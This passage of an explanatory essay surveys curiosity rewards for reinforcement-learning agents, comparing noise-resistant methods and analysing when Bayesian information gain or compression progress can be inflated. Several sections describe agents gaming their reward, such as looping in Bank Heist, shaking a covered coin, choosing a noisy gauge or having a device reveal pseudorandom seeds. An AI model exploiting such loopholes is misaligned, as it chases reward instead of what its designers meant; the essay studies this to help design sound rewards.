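Predicting a larger variance shrinks the first term but raises the second. The sum is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error divided by λ, which is the average squared error itself when λ = 1.

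A weakness of the formula is that it doesn't separate errors due to noise from errors due to incomplete learning. A network that still predicts a learnable corridor badly can learn to expect those errors, which shrinks the corridor's reward before the agent has learned it. In their 2021 account of the method, Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that it may not subtract exactly the irreducible part of the error, and that its variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent most needs them.

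The method did well in their own tests. It eventually gave equal rewards for the predictable and the random digits, and the television in the grid world hardly affected it. It also coped with randomness that was already part of the Atari game Bank Heist. In that game, the player drives a car through mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves. An agent with Pathak's reward kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, and it could not predict when the dynamite would explode. Adding the variance output to the same reward prevented this. The game score alone would not have revealed the problem, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car while the agent was stuck in this loop, which raised its score.

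However, the method's performance depends heavily on its settings. In the grid world with the television present, the agent reached 92 new states with λ at 0.1. With λ at 1, the value at which predicted variance should match the error, it reached 5 with the television and 85 without it. A designer who tuned the agent in an environment without noise could easily miss this drop.

### Comparing the world model with a slow copy

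Rewards for learning progress don't require a direct estimate of noise. But Schmidhuber's one-step version can keep giving a small reward for every toss of a fair coin. Comparing the current world model with a much older one should give a steadier measure of progress.

The designer then has to decide how old the comparison model should be. With a fixed lag, the agent has to keep every version in between, and Kim and colleagues found it impractical to keep more than three. With a lag of one update, the two models were often too similar to produce a useful reward, and in seven of eight experiments the agent showed no clear preference for anything in the room. A very long lag leads to overestimates of how much the agent still has to gain.

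Their solution needs only one extra model, a slow copy whose weights drift toward those of the current one. After each update,

slow copy ← γ × slow copy + (1 − γ) × current model

and the agent receives

reward = error of the slow copy − error of the current model

They set γ to 0.9995. If the current model stopped changing, the slow copy would close half the gap in about 1,400 updates.

On pure noise, both models end up predicting the average, so the reward is close to zero. It may even be slightly negative. The agent computes the reward before training on the new observation, so fitting one random outcome earns nothing from that outcome. The current model's guess about a coin fluctuates around 0.5 while the slow copy stays closer to 0.5, which gives the current model the slightly larger squared error. (Forgetting something and relearning it could still count as progress, a weakness that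 has nothing to do with noise.)

Kim and colleagues compared how accurately each agent's final world model predicted new situations with the accuracy of an agent that turned at random. In the room with three noisy quadrants, the slow-copy reward led to 13.8 times the random agent's accuracy, and the one-update lag led to 2.5 times. Rewarding disagreement led to 0.76 times the random agent's accuracy, and rewarding prediction error led to 0.59 times.

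These conditions were favourable. The researchers gave the agent the spheres' positions instead of images, told the world model which spheres affected each other, and plotted the best five of ten runs. The results show what the method can do when it works, but they are weaker evidence of how often it works.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring, also compares old and new errors, but it doesn't keep an old world model. A second network, the error model, learns how large the old model's errors usually were. The procedure is as follows:

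1. The world model predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. The agent puts that error, with the observation and action that led to it, into a short queue of recent errors.
3. At regular intervals, the world model trains on the agent's past experience. The error model trains on the queue, so it learns what error the previous version typically made in each situation.
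4. At each step, the agent receives the error model's prediction minus the current world model's actual error.

If an update has made the world model better at predicting a corridor, the world model's error there is lower than the error model predicted, and the agent receives a reward. On static, the old and new errors are the same on average, so the average reward is zero. Because the reward is logarithmic, halving an error gives the same reward whether the error was large or small.

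Hou and colleagues define the noisy TV problem formally by splitting each observation into two parts:

observation = predictable part + noise

The predictable part depends on the environment's next state and the agent's action. The noise is unlearnable and independent of how the environment works. As the noise grows, it outweighs the predictable part, and rewards based on error or novelty increasingly follow the noise. This definition fits static on a wall well, but it leaves out randomness in the next state itself, such as sticky actions or the banks that reappear in random places. Passing a test built on it therefore doesn't show that a method handles that randomness.

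The paper also proves that, if the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, an idealised version of the reward is never smaller than a fixed multiple of the information gain. Under a further condition, one is zero exactly when the other is. Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't establish that, because one observation could still earn a larger reward than another while providing less information. The idealised reward also averages over the agent's prior beliefs about the model's parameters, whereas the working algorithm averages one model's recent errors.

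The evidence therefore comes mostly from the experiments. In the digit test, the rewards for predictable and random pairs both reached zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps, and before then it gave higher rewards for random pairs, so an agent would have favoured them for a while.

The table shows what share of the possible positions and speeds the car in a valley explored, with and without the action that freezes it and shows random numbers.

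| Reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from stored observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Noise lowered Learning Progress Monitoring's score the least, but its lead over disagreement under noise is uncertain because the scores are averages of five runs and its own had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Without noise, disagreement explored considerably more. The last row contrasts with Mavor-Parker and colleagues' finding that noise hardly affected their method in the grid world. That method's low score without noise suggests that it was poorly suited to this task.

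In the three-dimensional maze, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,434 of the 2,176 places with the wall of static and 1,340 with the random photographs. In the quiet maze they visited about 1,269, calculated from the paper's overall average, slightly fewer than the 1,276 visited by agents using the memory-based method. Noise is unlikely to have helped the agents explore, so differences of this size probably reflect variation between runs.

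Scores in the Atari games changed little when Hou and colleagues added noise, falling by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down and rising by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. In Montezuma's Revenge, their method began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million. Its reward faded as exploration slowed and rose sharply when the agent reached a new area, as a reward for learning should. In a grid with deadly lava and no television, the method did about as well as Pathak's reward, so its extra components seem to help mainly where there is noise.

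### Curiosity-Critic and the half-noisy grid

Learning Progress Monitoring compares the current error with past error, while Curiosity-Critic (Bhaskara and Wang, April 2026) compares the current error with what it will eventually be.

They start from an ideal that would be too expensive to compute. After every update, the agent would re-examine everything it had ever observed and receive the total fall in error. Consider what one observation contributes to that total over the whole of training. Each update changes the error on it a little, and when all the changes are added up, the intermediate values cancel. What remains is

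error when first observed − error at the end of training

The agent can therefore receive this difference as a single reward when it makes the observation, if it can estimate the final error. That error should be near zero for a learnable observation and as large as the noise for a noisy one.

A small network, the critic, supplies the estimate. After each update of the world model, the critic learns to predict the remaining error. The agent's reward is the world model's error before the update minus the critic's prediction. The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict.

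Bhaskara and Wang tested this on a grid of 30 × 30 cells. Each of the 450 cells in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The world model receives the cell's row and column and predicts its pattern. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary, can move in four directions, and has 35,000 steps. The researchers then measure the world model's average error on the left half, which is learnable. A perfect model would score 0, and a model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would score 7.07. The table gives averages over five runs.

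| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Last 5,000 steps spent in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation, given the location | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random exploration) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
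| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation, given the pattern | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

The method in the first row uses knowledge no real agent would have, so its result is the best a critic could achieve. The learned critic came close. After only 400 steps, its estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true noise level. Curiosity-Critic got the error below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, while one-step learning progress needed 34,400.

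One-step learning progress did worse than random exploration, although on average it should favour learnable cells. Bhaskara and Wang's explanation is that the agent is rewarded for a single update on a single pattern, not for the average. One update can greatly reduce error in either half of the grid, and when this happens by chance at a noisy cell, the reward draws the agent back there. Random exploration is unaffected by these rewards, and on an open grid without walls it soon reaches the learnable half. It would do much worse if the agent had to find its way through a maze to reach anything learnable.

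Two details of the set-up may have further increased the reward for noisy cells. First, the world model trains on a pattern before the second measurement of its error on that pattern, so part of the drop in error comes from fitting random pixels, and later visits undo that fit. Second, the researchers replaced negative rewards with zero, so a reward that is +1 or −1 with equal chance averages 0.5 instead of zero. Kim and colleagues' one-update lag did better than random exploration. It measured both errors before training on the new observation, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

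The critic avoids much of this by pooling what it learns from many visits, and from cells in the same row or column. The grid also makes the critic's task easy. Once the world model predicts 0.5 for every pixel of a noisy cell, each pixel is off by one half whether it is black or white, so the total error is 7.07 at every visit. If the total error varied between visits, the critic's reward would fluctuate too, even with a perfect estimate of the average.

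The time agents spent in each half doesn't fully explain the ranking. The agents with a bonus for rarely visited cells spent more of their time in the learnable half than random explorers did, yet finished with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to time wasted on noisy cells, but the random explorers spent more time there. The order in which an agent visits cells may also matter, since a network that trains on one observation at a time can lose what it learned earlier.

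The performance of random network distillation depended heavily on its input. It was the best of the existing methods when given the agent's location, but almost as bad as prediction error when given the pattern on display, because random patterns never become familiar. Curiosity-Critic received only the location. Its designers have not yet tested it on agents that must work from noisy images, and did not compare it with Learning Progress Monitoring or with disagreement among several models.

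### Slow starts and wrong estimates

These repairs need data before they work. At the start of training, the memory is empty, the models' predictions differ from each other as much on noise as on anything else, and the variance output has not yet learned which images are random. Noise can therefore attract the agent for a while, and this may happen again each time the agent meets a new kind of noise. Learning Progress Monitoring avoids part of the problem by giving no intrinsic reward until its queue of errors is full.

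These designs also require extra computation. Disagreement requires the most, since the amount grows with the number of world models. The slow copy and the critic each add one network, and the critic can be much smaller than the world model.

The critic can recover more easily from underestimating the noise than from overestimating it. If its estimate is too low, the reward stays high and the agent keeps returning. Bhaskara and Wang point out that each return gives the critic more data, so its estimate rises until the reward disappears. If the estimate is too high, the reward is low, so the agent stays away and the critic gets no new data from that place to correct the error. A skill that takes long practice before any improvement shows is especially likely to be mistaken for noise. In the grid, every agent moved at random on 30% of its steps, which would sometimes have taken it back to cells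 it had been avoiding. In a large maze, random steps might never take an agent back to such places.

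## Can an ideal Bayesian learner inflate its information gain?

The noise-resistant designs all have to estimate how much an agent is learning, and the estimates can be wrong. An ideal Bayesian learner doesn't need to estimate this. It assigns a probability to every hypothesis about its environment, one of which is true, and updates those probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule after each observation, with no limit on computation. If its initial uncertainty is finite and what it is learning about stays fixed, its total expected information gain has a limit that no choice of actions can raise. But the learner can gain information without limit if it can keep changing what it is learning about and observing it again.

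### Why the expected total has a limit

The proof uses the fact that an ideal learner can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. In the coin example, the agent starts with even odds that the coin is fair or two-headed. Heads, which has probability 3/4, lowers its belief in the fair coin to 1/3, and tails, which has probability 1/4, raises it to 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as before the flip.

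Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, use this fact to prove that information gains add up in expectation. For two observations,

expected gain from both = expected gain from the first + expected gain from the second

where the agent measures each gain on the right from its beliefs just before that observation. The same rule extends to any number of observations. The sum is the mutual information between the unknown and the agent's history, which is the record of its actions and observations:

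expected total gain = entropy of initial beliefs − expected entropy of final beliefs

For a countable set of hypotheses, entropy can't be negative, so the agent's total information gain can't exceed its initial entropy. Planning can't raise this limit, because the agent learns nothing about which hypothesis is true until it sees the result of its action.

A known source of noise, such as the coin known to be fair, adds nothing to the sum. The agent also gains nothing from observations it writes for itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau) describes one way an agent could do this, a "delusion box" that gives it direct control over its inputs.

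Practical methods use the same sum. *VIME* (2016) describes the common practice of rewarding the agent at each step with the mutual information between the next state and the parameters of its world model. Exact planning is rarely possible. In Sun and colleagues' algorithm, each extra planning step multiplies the computation by the number of actions times the number of observations. With four of each, planning ten steps ahead means considering about a trillion cases.

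The limit applies to what the agent expects given its own beliefs, which may be badly wrong. Suppose it is 99% sure that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. The entropy of its belief is only 0.08 bits, so it expects to learn almost nothing from tossing the coin. If the coin is fair and the first toss comes up tails, the agent gains 6.6 bits. It would not have sought this gain, and it can't get it again unless it forgets what it learned.

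The initial entropy must also be finite. Sun and colleagues consider a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The expected total information gain grows without limit, with the logarithm of the number of tosses. It is about 2.7 bits after 100 tosses, 6.0 after 10,000 and 9.4 after a million. This is real learning, since each hundredfold increase in tosses gives the agent roughly one more decimal digit of the coin's bias. But after a million tosses, the next one adds less than a millionth of a bit, so an agent with anything else to learn would have had reason to leave the coin long before then.

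Richer environments can provide reward faster. Sun and colleagues describe an endless supply of gambling machines, each with more possible outcomes than the last. If new machines become available quickly enough, the expected total reward is infinite even with discounting. They conclude that the reward only makes sense if the environment's total information, or the speed at which it grows, is bounded.

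### What a single run can pay

Individual runs can exceed the limit, as when an agent that saw heads and then tails earned 1.67 bits on a question worth 1 bit. Sun and colleagues simulated a longer case, in which an agent learned the probabilities of three possible outcomes from 1,000 random draws. The sum of the one-step gains rose throughout, because no gain can be negative. The distance between the agent's initial and current beliefs rose and fell, because some draws pushed its beliefs back toward their starting point. By the end, the sum and the distance were far apart.

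Some researchers avoid this by rewarding the agent for the fall in the entropy of its beliefs. This fall equals the information gain on average, but it can be negative, so rises and falls cancel and the total reward on any run is the initial entropy minus the final entropy. But the agent loses reward whenever good evidence makes it less certain. If an observation lowers its confidence in a claim from 99% to 50%, the agent loses 0.92 bits under this formula and gains 2.3 bits under the Kullback–Leibler formula.

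The agent can't exploit these fluctuations, because it has to choose its action before it knows whether the run will be lucky. But they make the reward harder to learn from. In simulations reported in *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), belief changes measured on single observations were erratic and often spiked for no clear reason. The paper proposes a rival measure, but its result is consistent with the problem that Bhaskara and Wang found with one-step learning progress in their half-noisy grid.

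### The knowledge-seeking agent

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define an ideal agent whose only goal is to gather as much information about its environment as possible. In the case that interests them most, the agent's hypotheses include every environment, random or not, that a computer program could describe, and its initial beliefs favour simpler programs. They prove that the agent doesn't count noise as information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

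Viteri and colleagues point out a restriction on the last result. The predictions cover only what could happen from the point the agent has reached, so they exclude opportunities it has already lost. An agent that skipped a one-time inspection may never learn what the inspection would have shown.

No computer could run this agent over all those hypotheses. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested small versions of it in a 10 × 10 maze. One tile held a dispenser that paid out on three quarters of the steps the agent spent there. That tile looked the same as an empty one, so the agent could find the dispenser only by standing on it. The researchers compared an agent rewarded for information gain with two agents rewarded for improbable observations, one receiving the surprisal and the other minus the probability of what it saw. All three updated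 explicit beliefs by Bayes' rule and planned six steps ahead by simulating possible futures. The results are averages over 50 runs.

In one version, the agents knew the layout of the maze and were unsure only of where the dispenser was. It could be on any of 100 tiles, so finding it provided at most 6.6 bits of information. Once the first payout revealed its location, the agent rewarded for information gain had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. The other two stayed at the dispenser because its payouts were the only thing they still couldn't predict. Random wandering is a poor way to explore, so the information-gain agent covered only slightly more of the maze than the others.

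In the other version, the agents were unsure about each tile separately, and the agent rewarded for information gain explored considerably more than either of the other agents. In one illustrated run, it found the dispenser early, moved on, and had seen more than 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still gaining a little information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit improved its estimate of the tile's chance of paying out, as with the coin of unknown bias.

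The comparison with surprisal is not quite fair. The planning method requires a maximum possible reward, and surprisal has none, so the researchers had to choose one arbitrarily. The agent rewarded with minus the probability is the better comparison because it did not have this problem, and it still explored less than the information-seeking agent.

Aslanides and colleagues also describe a purer trap, a tile that shows random symbols from a set so large that each symbol is less probable than anything the agent expects to see elsewhere. When the tile is beside the starting point, the agents rewarded for improbable observations stay there and stop exploring, while the one rewarded for information gain explores normally. These simulations show that the theory still holds when agents plan approximately. They provide little evidence about neural networks, which have no exact beliefs to update.

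### Two bits, sooner or later

In an example from Viteri and colleagues, an agent either inspects an alarm machine at the start or watches its random display, and it can hear the alarm in both cases. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the alarm never ringing. If the alarm does ring, each further delay is half as likely as the one before. These beliefs have an entropy of exactly 2 bits, so no policy can expect to gain more information than that.

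The table shows how much information about the alarm an agent expects to have gained after each time the alarm could ring. The figures follow from the initial beliefs.

| Chances to ring so far | After inspecting | After choosing the display |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1.50 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | 1.75 bits | 1.30 bits |
| 3 | 1.88 bits | 1.59 bits |
| No end | 2 bits | 2 bits |

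Inspection is ahead at every finite time, so an agent that discounts later rewards at all will inspect. Without discounting, the two policies tie at 2 bits, because an agent that skips the inspection eventually learns as much, on average, by waiting. Each silent moment makes it less likely that the alarm will ever ring, and after ten of them this agent puts the chance at about one in a thousand.

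Viteri and colleagues still count the tie as a failure because they judge a policy by how useful its record is in the worst possible world. However long the agent has listened, there is a possible world in which the alarm rings later. This loss is negligible to a designer who trusts the agent's initial beliefs, but not to one who wants a guarantee for every possible delay. Either way, the agent has not inflated its reward, because it never expects more than the 2 bits that the question is worth.

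The tie requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with a nonzero initial probability, the undiscounted total always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher.

### Measures of belief change that can be inflated

Other ways of measuring how far beliefs move do not add up so neatly. Orseau and colleagues also proposed two alternatives to information gain:

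absolute change = Σ |new probability − old probability|

Hellinger change = Σ (√new probability − √old probability)²

The sums run over all the hypotheses. The learner gets no reward under either formula for observing a known source of noise, because the observation doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis.

Viteri and colleagues found a different weakness using an example with four hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can reveal all four at once, or it can reveal three one at a time and never learn the fourth. The table gives the undiscounted totals, including the total for squared change, which is the sum of the squared differences in probability.

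| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Squared change | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change | 1.875 | 3 |
| Hellinger change | 1.5 | 1.76 |

An agent rewarded for absolute or Hellinger change chooses to learn less. Viteri and colleagues prove that this also holds for any discount factor of at least 0.9.

The arithmetic for absolute change shows why. Each of the 16 possible strings starts with probability 1/16. Learning one bit rules out half of the remaining strings and doubles the probability of the others. The eliminated strings lose 1/2 in total and the others gain 1/2, so the reward is 1, however many strings remained. Learning all four bits at once raises the probability of the true string by 15/16 and lowers that of the other fifteen by 1/16 each, for a reward of 1.875. A single observation can earn at most 2, but there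 is no limit on the number of observations.

An agent could exploit this without giving up any information by choosing a less accurate gauge. Suppose it wants to learn one hidden bit. A perfect gauge reveals the bit in one reading, for an absolute change of 1. If a gauge is right only 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the agent's belief moves back and forth before it settles. Without discounting, the expected changes add up to about 6.9, or about 69 if the gauge is right 51% of the time. The agent eventually learns the same bit in each case, but its expected reward grows without limit as the gauge's accuracy approaches 50%. By contrast, an agent rewarded for information gain expects 1 bit from any of these gauges.

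Here an ideal learner games its reward even though it updates its beliefs correctly and the unknown does not change. Whether it is safe to reward belief change therefore depends on how the agent measures the change. Information gain and squared change cannot be gamed this way because their expected total depends only on where the beliefs start and end.

### A coin under a cup

An agent can still inflate its information gain if it can make an outcome uncertain again after observing it. Suppose an agent is rewarded for information about which face of a coin under a cup is currently up. It knows the coin is fair, so after shaking the cup it gives each face a probability of one half. It lifts the cup, sees heads, and earns 1 bit. It can then cover the coin and shake again to earn another bit.

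The shake raises the agent's uncertainty from zero back to 1 bit. The agent gets no reward for the shake, since it has observed nothing, but it gets no penalty either. Looking again earns another bit, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely while learning nothing that will still be true after the next shake.

The coin example is a thought experiment, but its result follows directly from the formula. Sun and colleagues' proof doesn't cover it because they assume that the unknown depends only on the environment. Linke and colleagues attach a similar condition when they call maximising information gain the optimal approach in a "stationary" setting, meaning one that doesn't change. After seeing heads, the agent is certain of heads, but it knows that shaking the cup will lower its probability of heads to one half. It can predict this change in its belief because the belief after the shake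 is about a new fact, the coin's new position.

The agent can gain at most 1 bit from each position, but 100 shakes create 100 positions with 100 bits of entropy in total. By shaking more, the agent can therefore keep raising the limit on its total information gain without ever exceeding it.

This could keep an agent from exploring at all. With a discount factor of 0.99, shaking and looking forever is worth about 50 bits. In the maze that Aslanides and colleagues used, finding the dispenser was worth at most 6.6 bits. If the agent had such a cup at the entrance, it would lose about 7 bits by interrupting the routine for 15 steps, which is more than it could gain from the search. An object containing more information would give the agent even more reason to stay. A shuffled pack of 52 cards contains nearly 226 bits, which the agent could collect again after every shuffle.

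The noisy TV poses the same problem as the cup if a designer treats the television's current channel as a hidden state that the agent should find out. Pressing the button is then like shaking the cup, and seeing the picture is like looking at the result. When an observation reveals the state completely, the information gained about the state equals the surprisal of the observation, so the agent earns as much as one rewarded for surprisal.

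Looking repeatedly is sometimes legitimate. A guard who checks every hour whether a door is locked gains information about a changing state, and needs that information to do the job. But the formula gives the same reward for checking a door that other people open as for checking a coin that the agent shakes itself.

### Information about states and about rules

The designer chooses which unknown to measure information gain about. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) notes that earlier work applied it to the weights of a neural network. Those weights describe how the environment behaves, but the same formula also applies to a different kind of unknown, such as which face a coin shows.

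Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, separates information about hidden states, such as which face is up, from information about the parameters of the agent's model, such as the coin's chance of heads. Its agents score a plan partly by how much of each they expect to gain from it. If the coin that is either fair or two-headed lies under the cup after a shake, the first look yields 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 concern which coin it is and 0.50 concern which face is up, given the coin. An agent rewarded only for learning about the coin would treat those 0.50 bits as irreducible randomness, while an agent also rewarded for learning about states would be rewarded for them too.

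As the agent keeps shaking and looking, the first part shrinks to zero. If the coin is fair, the second part rises to 1 bit per look and stays there. Active inference also scores how well the expected observations match the ones the agent prefers. If the agent has no preference between heads and tails and shaking is free, the term for states favours shaking and looking. A strong enough preference for something else can outweigh it.

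A designer could close the gap by rewarding only information about parameters. The agent would then ignore the cup, but the reward would also give it no reason to check where a person is standing before it moves, because the person's position is a state too. The designer could instead reward information about the state at one fixed time, such as how the coin lay at noon. Later shakes can't change that fact, so Sun and colleagues' assumption holds again, and the agent can earn at most 1 bit.

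An agent rewarded for information about a fixed starting state can collect reward forever if the designer defines that state with unlimited precision. Suppose the agent knows the chaotic rule x → 4x(1 − x) but sees only whether x is above or below one half. Each reading depends on further binary digits of the starting point, so it yields 1 bit of information about that point. The starting point never changes and the agent updates perfectly, but the reward continues because there are infinitely many digits to learn. If the designer instead rewards information about only the first 20 binary digits, the agent can expect no more than 20 bits in total, however long it watches.

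## Can a limited learner set itself puzzles and be paid for solving them?

An ideal Bayesian learner has unlimited time to think, so it learns nothing from being shown the answer to a calculation. A real agent can have all the data that determine an answer and still be unable to work it out. If it is rewarded for finding structure in old data, it receives that reward when it gets the answer. A capable enough agent could therefore set itself puzzles and collect a large reward for each solution while learning nothing useful about its surroundings. The support for this claim is argument and calculation. The closest behaviour researchers have observed is in language models that write problems for other models to solve.

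### Rewarding shorter descriptions

The reward at issue is compression progress, the formal version of Schmidhuber's idea that an agent should earn reward for finding new regularities. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes that an agent store everything it does and observes, keep looking for shorter ways to encode that record, and receive the number of bits it saves:

compression progress = length of old description − length of new description

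Both descriptions must cover the same record. Each includes the program that reconstructs the data and any details the program fails to predict, so the agent gains nothing by moving the data into a large program.

Suppose an agent has watched a blinking light and stored 10,000 observations, each taking one bit. When it finds the rule, it replaces the list with a program of perhaps 100 bits and receives a reward of 9,900 bits, the storage it saved. Further blinks bring almost no reward, because the agent can already predict them.

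Schmidhuber hoped that this one principle would explain much of science, art and humour. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that shortens the records of many falling objects, and Einstein's theory saves more bits by explaining the deviations from Newton's predictions. Listeners like a song that contains a new pattern but is familiar enough for them to find it. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) analyses a joke that lists the "Four Big F's" of animal life as feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The last word breaks the pattern and takes extra bits to store until the reader sees how it fits, and Schmidhuber equates the fun with the bits saved at that moment.

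These examples show that the theory can describe such pleasures, but they are weak evidence that compression causes them, because almost any enjoyable discovery can be redescribed as finding a pattern. Schmidhuber suggested a better test, in which people rate their enjoyment while they learn to predict a sequence, and researchers check whether enjoyment peaks when the predictions improve fastest.

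### Encrypting a string and revealing the key

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) reports and analyses an objection that Steve Rayhawk raised in 2009. The objection relies on a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string. The seed determines every bit, but the output of a good generator looks like coin tosses to anyone who lacks the seed and has limited computing time.

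The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same objection after Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. In his version, the agent builds a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros with a secret key and then reveals the key. A common kind of cipher combines the message with a pseudorandom string made from the key. If the message is all zeros, the encrypted message is that string, and the two versions of the objection are the same.

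With a seed of 1,000 bits, the routine goes as follows:

1. The device picks a random seed and hides it.
2. It expands the seed into a million bits and shows them to the agent.
3. The agent finds no pattern, so it stores all million bits.
4. The device reveals the seed.
5. The agent replaces the string with the seed and a short program for the generator.

The description of the string shrinks from 1,000,000 bits to about 1,000, and the agent receives a reward of about 999,000 bits. The device then picks a new seed and the routine starts again. The device must pick the seed because an agent that chose it would already have it in its record.

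Hardly anything else could give the agent as much reward, because it can't save more bits than it takes in, and here it saves about 99.9% of them. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at roughly 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, the agent would read the string in ten seconds, and its reward would average nearly 100,000 bits per second for as long as the device kept running. A planet's orbit gives much less reward, because once the agent knows the law, it can predict most of what it sees.

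A defender of the theory could reply that the agent has made a real discovery, since the string did have a short description and the agent now has it. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program generates them all, and recognising them would surely count as progress. The formula counts only the bits saved on past data, so it treats the two discoveries alike, even though π also turns up in geometry and physics while the seed explains only one string.

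Whether the agent earns reward for a second seed depends on what the designer counts as the compressor. In Schmidhuber's basic measure, the compressor is a program that reproduces this particular record, so each new string takes up a million bits until the device reveals its seed. A designer could instead score the agent's general method for shortening records. After the first round, that method would include testing whether any number the device reveals is a seed. The second seed would not improve the method, so the agent would earn no reward for it. But under this scoring, an agent that always searched for patterns by the same method would earn no reward for discovering gravity either.

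### Charging for computing time

Looks argues that the size of the reward depends on how the agent weighs a program's length against its running time, and on which programs it can find.

Suppose first that running time is not penalized. The agent can then store the first 1,020 bits of the string, along with a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces those bits and then prints the rest. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds, so the chance that some wrong seed also matches is about one in a million. This description is almost as short as the seed, and the agent can write it before the device reveals anything, so revealing the seed barely shortens the description.

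No computer could ever finish running that program. A machine that tested a billion billion seeds per second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds. Schmidhuber's alternative measure therefore charges for time:

cost = program length in bits + log₂(running time in steps)

Under this rule, halving the running time is worth one bit. Searching all seeds of n bits takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, which counts as n + log₂ n bits. Looks considers a string 2ⁿ bits long. Printing it takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so the running time counts as about n bits even when the agent has the seed. Having the seed therefore saves only about log₂ n bits, which is 10 bits when n is 1,000.

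This reassuring result depends on a string exponentially longer than its seed, and no one could store a string of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits. Printing a million bits takes about 2²⁰ steps, which adds only 20 bits to the total charge. With a million-bit string, the seed saves nearly the whole charge for the search, or about 1,000 bits. An agent that can choose the seed's length can earn far more. If the seed has 500,000 bits, the total charge for the search program is about a million bits, no less than for storing the string outright. Revealing the seed halves that charge, and the agent earns about 500,000 bits.

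A designer can also impose a fixed time limit. The 2010 overview says that in practice a compressor must keep up with incoming data, using a constant number of instructions per second. The search program exceeds any such limit, so it doesn't count as a description, and the agent earns the full saving. The table gives the reward for a single million-bit string under each rule, leaving out the small fixed length of the generator's program.

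| Treatment of running time | 1,000-bit seed | 500,000-bit seed |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Logarithmic charge | About 1,000 bits | About 500,000 bits |
| Fixed limit | About 999,000 bits | About 500,000 bits |

Looks concludes that the problem disappears when computing time is not a constraint, but that Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with too little computing power to search every seed. The objection still holds for those agents, and the logarithmic time penalty protects them less than Looks's example suggests.

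### Weighting what is worth compressing

To fix this, Looks proposes weighting data by importance in advance. The learner would be rewarded for progress on the knowledge in books or on images of human faces, but not for progress on a pseudorandom string. Looks calls this less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical, and thinks it is closer to human curiosity. In Looks's view, people care about faces and relationships from the start, and even music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience.

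The repair removes much of the appeal of compression progress, which seemed to guide an agent's exploration without a list of worthwhile subjects. With weights, the designers supply that list, and compression progress only directs the agent's attention among the subjects on it.

Weights on kinds of data may not be enough, either. Suppose books carry a high weight, and the device encrypts a book that the agent has already read. The encrypted text looks random. Once the agent has the key, it can describe the text as a known book plus a short key, which saves almost the entire length of the text. Basing the weight on the decrypted content gives the agent a large reward for a book it already knew. Basing it on how the text looked before decryption avoids this, but also gives no reward for deciphering a book that is new to the agent. The designers would have to consider where a puzzle came from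 as well as what it contains.

Schmidhuber has his own reasons to distrust fixed weights. The 2010 overview criticises Douglas Lenat's discovery program EURISKO because its built-in measure of interest became less suitable as the program created new concepts. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, similarly criticise OMNI, which asks language models what a human would find interesting, because something that helps a person learn may not help a machine with a different design and different knowledge. These are fair criticisms of a fixed list, but they don't show that an agent without one would leave the device alone.

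### Schmidhuber's replies

The 2010 overview, which thanks Looks for comments, takes several positions relevant to the seed and the device, though it discusses neither.

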